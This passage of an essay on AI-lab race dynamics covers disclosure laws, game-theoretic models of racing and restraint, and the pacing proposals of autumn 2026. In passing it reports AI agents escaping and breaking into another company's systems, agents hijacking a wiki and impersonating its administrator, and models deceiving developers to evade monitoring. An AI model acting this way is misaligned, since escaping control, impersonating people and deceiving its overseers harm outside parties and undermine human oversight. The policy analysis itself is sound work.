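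That would be difficult, since the same finding is often evidence of both. With only about five labs at the frontier, a private briefing could also leak within days, and the labs left out would complain that the government was helping their competitors. Partial publicity is more realistic when the news goes to people outside the race, such as the companies that maintain widely used software.

### What the law required in late 2026

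California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, labs can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

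| | What the public sees | What only officials see | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Each large lab's safety framework, and a summary of its risk assessments for each new model | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents | At release for new models; every three months, or on another schedule the lab sets, for internal use; 15 days for incidents |
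| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, reports on models and a list of registered developers | Contact details | 72 hours for incidents |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework and model reports | By release for model reports; 2 to 15 days for serious incidents, depending on the harm |

None of the three requires a lab to publish how fast it is advancing internally, which is what rivals would most need to know to hold back together. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a lab to publish a report when it deploys a model, but doesn't count internal use as deployment. A lab could therefore use a model for months to help build its successor before the public heard of either. The lab would have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that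 use, but it may propose its own reasonable schedule for these summaries, and the law exempts them from public records requests.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It includes loss of control if this causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An incident like the one in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped and broke into another company's systems, might not qualify if nobody was hurt. From 2027 the state must publish an annual report that anonymizes and combines the details of incidents. This comes close to the hazard-only summary, although readers may be able to guess which lab an incident involved because there are only a few.

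New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, but the final act dropped a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. PolicyRisk lists a fine of $1,000 a day for missing or false registration details. That is trivial for companies of this size, but the attorney general can sue over more serious failures.

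The EU code gives officials the most information. Labs that sign it show the EU's AI Office their full reports, redacted only where national security law requires it. Under the AI Act, a developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, which can be well before training ends. This notice would be as useful to a rival as to a regulator, so its effect on the risk of a race depends largely on whether officials can keep it confidential. Most leading American labs signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

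### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

These laws mainly specify what labs must report. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) focuses on what should happen after a report is made. Dual-use capabilities have both peaceful and harmful uses, such as finding flaws in software. Under the paper's proposal, anyone who discovers one in an AI model, whether a developer, an outside tester or a user, would report it to a US government coordinator. The coordinator would assess the report and pass the important ones to the agencies and companies that can prepare defenses. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.

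This approach is modeled on how security researchers handle software flaws. They tell the software's maker privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. Unlike a flaw that users have patched, an AI capability doesn't go away, and other labs will probably have it within months. The coordinator therefore helps mainly by giving defenders a head start.

Anthropic did something similar on its own when it chose which partners got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. A government coordinator would have less commercial interest in that choice and could combine reports from several labs without naming the labs. The proposal should appeal to people who think a disclosure's effect depends on its channel. But it does little for public oversight, and the defenders may include a lab's rivals, as Anthropic's partners included Google.

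### Whether a compulsory wait makes models worse

A government could also require labs to announce that a model is finished and then wait before releasing it. Hassabis's idea of giving a US standards body 30 days with each new model is a mild version. In a preliminary paper, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) argues that such a rule would backfire.

In Qi's model, two firms each decide when to release. Quality improves with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Better models are also safer. Whoever releases first gets 70% of the market. With the paper's baseline numbers, a firm without competitors would wait until time 2.40, when quality is 91% of the maximum. With a competitor, a firm is willing to release as soon as 70% of the market with a poor model is worth as much as 30% with a good one. That happens at time 0.38, when quality is 32% of the maximum.

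Now the government requires firms to wait 0.19 between announcing a model and releasing it. Qi assumes that development stops at the announcement, because the regulator has to review a fixed version of the model. Firms therefore announce at 0.19 so that they can still release at 0.38, and quality falls to about 17%. If firms could keep improving their models during the wait, the wait would raise quality instead. Qi adds that quality falls only when competition is intense, and that a wait might be worthwhile if reviewers used it to filter out bad models.

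Even if development does stop, the result doesn't seem to follow from the model's own payoffs. The wait delays income equally for the firm that goes first and the firm that goes second, so it doesn't change when going first becomes worthwhile. Under the rule, announcing at 0.19 would be worth about 0.12 to a firm, while letting its rival go first would be worth about 0.21. Both firms should still be unwilling to announce before 0.38, and they would then release at 0.57 with the same quality as before. The wait would do the damage Qi describes if something else, such as a promise to a large customer, fixed the release date, because the review would then use up development time.

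Qi prefers a minimum quality standard, which would keep firms developing until about 2.64 and 93%. That conclusion holds within Qi's model, but regulators would have to be able to measure whether an AI system is safe enough. Qi notes that the EU has struggled to define its technical standards, and that a standard nobody can define may have the same effect as a waiting period.

### When race risk becomes an excuse

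If a rule lets labs withhold evidence because it could speed up rivals, they can use the same reason to withhold evidence that embarrasses them. Labs can also withhold evidence without giving a reason. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents turned out to have taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, with some of them impersonating its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known this for months, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026). There is no sign that the company cited race risk in this case, but a rule that accepted race risk as a justification would let other labs cite it in similar cases.

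SB 53 offers some protection against this. A lab may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A lab also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But the lab decides what to redact, and the law doesn't appoint anyone to check each justification.

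Reviewers would catch many abuses of redaction by asking whether a rival's engineers would do anything differently after reading the missing passage. News that a safety test failed, or that managers overruled a warning, would rarely help anyone train a better model. Race risk is therefore a weak reason to hide it, even if the lab has to leave out some technical details.

The test doesn't settle a case like Anthropic's, because evidence of very fast progress both alarms the public and helps competitors. In such cases, it would help if the evaluator could say which way the hidden evidence points, and if redactions expired after a fixed time unless the lab showed the material was still sensitive. An independent reviewer could also have the final say over redactions.

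Labs might be less willing to give evaluators access if they could not decide what to redact. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, and it might have given less without the right to redact. A law requiring labs to give evaluators access would solve this problem, but neither California nor New York has one.

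## Commitments that could hold labs to restraint

Better disclosure may not be enough to stop a race, because labs that know everything about each other can still race if each expects the others to. Faster safety research may not be enough either. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development, if the hazard rate rises in proportion to the leader's distance above the safety threshold. The labs then need a way to change what their rivals expect of them, or what they gain by racing.

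### Promises, contracts and penalties

The easiest commitment for a lab to make is an announcement that it will hold back, with no penalty if it doesn't. But a lab that plans to race also has a reason to make that announcement.

A conditional promise is stronger. Suppose lab A will hold back if B does and race if B races, and B knows that A can see its choice and respond in time. In the earlier table with a 5% risk of disaster, B then gets 0 by holding back and −9 by racing, so it holds back even though the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But if both labs make this promise and then race, neither has broken its word, so one lab still has to hold back first, or both have to start holding back together.

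An assurance contract removes the risk of going first, because each lab's promise binds only once enough others have signed. How many is enough depends on the payoffs. In the racing game with many labs, when a share ℓ of a lab's rivals race, the lab loses e·ℓ, and it gains θ − (1 − ℓ) if it races too. With θ = 0.6 and e = 1.5, each lab gets −0.9 if everyone races. If half of the labs sign and hold back while the others race, each signatory gets −0.75, which is better. But a signatory could gain 0.1 by breaking its promise, so the contract would need enforcement. If more than 60% sign, holding back becomes the best choice for signatories and non-signatories alike, and the contract needs no enforcement. When θ is above 1, racing is the better choice whatever the others do, so no number of signatures removes the need for enforcement.

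Treaties often take effect only once enough countries have ratified them. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer required ratification by at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, and it took effect in 1989. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but still isn't in force, because it needs ratification by 44 named countries. Requiring everyone to join protects signatories from being undercut, but it also lets any one of them block the treaty.

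A penalty changes the payoffs directly. If a lab that races loses f, its gain from racing is θ − (1 − ℓ) − f. With only private signals, a lab exactly at the threshold expects half of its rivals to race, so it gains k − 1/2 − f, where k is its signal. That is zero when

k = 1/2 + f.

Suppose θ is 0.6 and the noise in the signals has a standard deviation of 0.1. Without a penalty, 84% of labs race. A penalty of 0.2 raises the threshold to 0.7, so only 16% race. If everyone knew θ exactly, the same penalty would leave both equilibria in place, and only a penalty above 0.6 would rule out racing.

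Penalties can also counteract public news. In the earlier example of an impressive launch, the news lowered the threshold to 0.21 and 94% of labs raced. A known penalty of 0.2 would raise the threshold to 0.70 and reduce the share of labs that race to 34%. The threshold rises by much more than 0.2 because each lab knows that the penalty deters its rivals too.

These figures assume that every racing lab pays the fine. If a lab expects only a 25% chance of getting caught, the fine has to be 0.8 to have the same effect as a fine of 0.2 that is certain to be imposed. Penalties and conditional promises both depend on how quickly rivals or inspectors notice a sprint.

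### How fear of one committed racer spreads

So far the labs have been unsure about the facts but have understood each other's aims. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies two countries that are unsure about each other's aims. The payoffs also fit two labs. Each gets 0 if both hold back. A lab that races loses c, and also gains μ if it races alone. Only the lab knows its own c, which can stand for the danger as its leaders see it. A lab that holds back while its rival races loses d, which is larger than any possible c.

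Almost every lab therefore wants to do what its rival does. The exception is a lab whose cost is below μ, which races regardless. Suppose c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, μ is 0.1 and d is 15, so only 1% of labs are committed racers. A lab with a cost of 0.2 isn't one of them, but its rival might be. Racing spares it a 1% chance of losing 15 and gives it a 99% chance of gaining 0.1, which together are worth about 0.25. That is more than its cost, so it races too. Labs with slightly higher costs can work this out, and now they have more to fear:

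| Step | Share of labs that race |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 8 | 48% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 10 | 100% |

Both labs end up racing for certain, although 99% of labs would rather that neither did.

Baliga and Sjöström show that fear spreads to every lab if, for every cost c, the share of labs with costs below c, multiplied by d, is at least c. A gap in the range of costs can stop the spread. If every lab outside the 1% had a cost of at least 5, a benefit of 0.25 wouldn't persuade any of those labs to race. So the spread depends heavily on whether there are labs in the middle, which aren't reckless but are easily alarmed.

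Talk can help even when labs can lie without penalty. Suppose each lab first sends a message that is either "friendly" or "wary". With the numbers above, there is an equilibrium in which labs with costs between about 1.0 and 1.8 say they are wary and all the others say they are friendly. If both labs say they are wary, both hold back, since neither can be a committed racer. If only one does, both race. If both say they are friendly, labs with costs above 1.8 hold back, but those with costs below 1.0 race, having claimed to be friendly in the hope of racing alone.

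When the two labs can talk, both hold back about 68% of the time, compared with never when they can't. If μ is 0.01, so that only one lab in a thousand is a committed racer, this rises to 88%. Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk can bring the chance of an arms race as close to zero as one likes if committed racers are rare enough.

Fear spreads from aggressive labs to friendly ones through the wary labs in between. Once the wary labs have identified themselves, a friendly lab with much to lose from racing has to worry only about an aggressive lab posing as friendly, and it can tolerate that risk. Admitting wariness is also more informative than endorsing cooperation, because the most aggressive labs in this equilibrium all sound friendly. On that reading, Amodei's insistence on verification may be more reassuring than an unconditional offer. But there is always another equilibrium in which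 labs ignore what the others say and all of them race.

### Which costs make a promise believable

A lab can also back its words with a sacrifice. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they have less reason to start a preventive war. Their subject is states, and by restraint they mean not exploiting an advantage, whereas a lab shows restraint by building more slowly. Still, the four kinds of costly signal they discuss have fairly close equivalents for labs:

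| Signal | When the sender pays | Possible equivalent for a lab | Reduces the gain from racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that staff and customers would punish it for breaking | Yes |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Abandoning an expensive training run | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying for permanent outside inspectors | No |
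| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | A large deposit that it forfeits by racing | Yes |

Tying hands and reducible costs work like the penalty f. The other two signals can only reveal what kind of actor is sending them. Patell and Guest think these two reveal little about states, because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from seeming harmless and so would send them just as readily.

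That needn't be true of labs. Suppose again that θ is 0.6 and e is 1.5, and that a lab's rivals will hold back if they believe its promise and race if they don't. A lab that intends to match them gains 0.9 from being believed. A lab that values racing enough to race regardless gains only 0.5, because in this game a lab benefits less from racing when nobody else races. A sacrifice worth 0.7 would therefore make sense only for the first lab, so rivals could trust a lab that made it. If a lone racer could expect to win everything, it would gain more from being believed, and the signal would fail as Patell and Guest expect.

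Two of their other worries apply more directly to labs. A reputation or deposit that looks valuable today may seem trivial compared with building a far more powerful AI. A lab's leaders may also change, or may change their minds as that AI gets closer. Patell and Guest regard private assurances as cheap talk, but they suggest that regular contact helps when intentions change, because each meeting provides fresh evidence of them.

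OpenAI has already made some sacrifices of this kind. When it paused part of its training in August, it estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But Liu (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some commenters wondered whether labs would start citing safety to explain away disappointing training runs. Outsiders can hardly tell such an excuse from a real sacrifice, and a sacrifice persuades rivals only if they can see that the lab gave up something it wanted.

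### Safety frameworks with a way out

The leading labs have published frameworks describing the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. The three best-known frameworks all allow for the possibility that rivals will be less careful.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer: the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

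Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed more. The 2024 version allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Under the February 2026 version, Anthropic would delay a dangerous model while it had a significant lead, but not necessarily once it believed it had lost that lead.

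Particular kinds of news can trigger these clauses. A careless release triggers OpenAI's, and the company can check this because the release is public. Evidence, perhaps from a leak, that a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability could also trigger Anthropic's older clause. A benchmark score showing that a rival had caught up could trigger the newer one, even if that rival was taking every precaution. A lab that published such a score to impress customers could release Anthropic from its commitment to wait.

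If several labs have such clauses, one lab dropping its safeguards could also lead the others to drop theirs. Suppose five labs each have a 5% chance per year of dropping their safeguards for reasons of their own. If each would also follow any one of the others, the chance that all five drop them in a given year is about 23%. OpenAI's duty to acknowledge an adjustment helps public oversight, but the acknowledgment is also a disclosure that other labs may respond to.

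These clauses can still be defended, because few rivals would believe a lab's promise to hold back forever whatever anyone else did, and the lab might abandon it without warning. A clause that states its conditions is easier to believe, and it might deter a rival that would suffer if every lab lowered its safeguards. The clause would be safer if it required a confirmed lapse in safety, as OpenAI's does, and also set out how the lab would restore its safeguards. Otherwise a single false report could lower them for good.

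### The proposals of autumn 2026

The first public step was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July open letter with 1,171 signatures from employees of AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and Kaplan. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

The letter doesn't commit anyone to slow down, so there is no compliance to check. It may still have changed what labs expect of each other. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Each lab's leaders can now see that senior people at rival labs are worried, and that those people know the same about them. Employees can also impose part of the penalty f by leaving a company that breaks its commitments.

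The chief executives took up the idea in September. On September 11, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Amodei's essay appeared the next day. In it he warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. He wanted labs to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, and added that progress would still seem fast.

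It is almost impossible to check whether a lab has heeded a call to go slower than it otherwise would. When METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, nobody could tell whether the company had broken its word, because it had never specified a speed. That month, Amodei (2026) moved closer to something testable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

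The most useful of Anthropic's efforts may be the figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which cover how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Evaluators from several outside organizations are to monitor such figures from inside the company. Anthropic expects the figures to shift if labs coordinate on pacing. If it did slow down, it would probably move computing power away from building more capable models, and an evaluator could confirm that. Until then, rivals can see from the same figures that the company hasn't slowed down.

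### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's proposal came in two parts. In late November Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on perplexity. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) defines perplexity as a gauge of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one-half would have a perplexity of 2, and better predictions bring the number closer to 1. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a limit on perplexity also limits loss. A lab would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

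On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Brockman, extended this idea to superintelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going past each one. Altman and Brockman want every frontier lab to commit to never building superintelligence in a way that gives up human control.

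Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But for now the proposal is a conditional promise whose condition nobody can test. To make it an assurance contract, OpenAI would have to name the first limit and the labs that must sign before it takes effect. To add a penalty, it would also have to name who would test compliance and what a lab would forfeit by breaking the rules.

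Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. It misses what models learn later from reinforcement learning. Labs can shift the number by changing their training or the format of the test. And a limit on loss would push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. His figures for OpenAI's models illustrate the first objection:

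| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss as one another, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combined measure would be harder to game, but labs would have more to argue about before agreeing on a limit.

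Outsiders could check loss fairly easily if every lab ran its models on the same hidden text and adjusted for differences in how the models split it into tokens. At present each lab measures its own loss, so the levels of the two published curves aren't comparable. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also admits that it used only a small amount of text that its models hadn't seen in training.

By publishing its curve, OpenAI showed rivals that it was willing to give up some secrecy for the sake of a common limit, and Anthropic answered in kind within two weeks. This is a much clearer case of one lab responding to another than any of the model launches, because Kaplan names the cause and a lab can prepare such a reply in days. But the labs reciprocated openness, which is a smaller sacrifice than slowing down. OpenAI's curve also shows pretraining improving quickly again, and Mowshowitz takes it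 as further evidence that progress is accelerating. In the racing game, that is news of a higher θ, so the curve OpenAI published in support of a limit could also make its rivals hurry.

### Competition law, incumbents and outsiders

The first of three objections to nearly every agreement of this kind is that it may be illegal. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and a joint promise to improve products more slowly looks like such an agreement. In 1969 carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. Good intentions may not be a legal defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Even public statements can lead to legal action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher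 of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to invite a rival to end a price war.

Labs may jointly ask the government for a rule, and American law protects their right to do so. Each lab may also adopt a limit on its own, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. But each lab could drop such a limit at will, so it would bind them little more than talk. Labs that want a binding contract with penalties would probably need Congress to write the penalties into law or grant an exemption from competition law. Altman has linked the perplexity proposal to the White House Accord, under which labs agreed to establish safety standards. That link may make the government less likely to sue, but private companies can also bring competition cases.

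Critics also suspect that the leading companies want to protect themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questions whether the industry should police itself. A limit on capability would at least bind the leader first. Labs further back could continue at full speed until they reached it, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, so the leader would give up part of its advantage. A requirement to prove that safeguards work is more likely to protect incumbents, because a small company may not be able to afford the proof. Exempting models well below the frontier would reduce this problem. Karpf's objection to self-policing is harder to meet with commitments the labs write themselves,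 which is a reason to favor outside testers and legislation.

The last objection is that some developers won't join. Suppose a share h of each lab's rivals stay outside the agreement and always race. A signatory at the threshold then expects all of these holdouts and half of its other rivals to race, so with private signals the threshold becomes (1 − h)/2 + f, where f is the penalty on signatories that race. If a fifth of its rivals are holdouts, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4 without a penalty, and a penalty of 0.1 brings it back to 0.5. In this model, a modest penalty can therefore make up for a few holdouts. But signatories hold back while others gain on them, and voters or shareholders may not tolerate that for long.

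An agreement can also put pressure on outsiders. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join, which made staying out less attractive. Restricting sales of advanced chips, which few companies can make, could do the same for AI. Developers that mainly copy the leaders would also slow down once there was less to copy. Open models are only about four months behind, though, so signatories would soon learn how much of the outsiders' progress had depended on copying.
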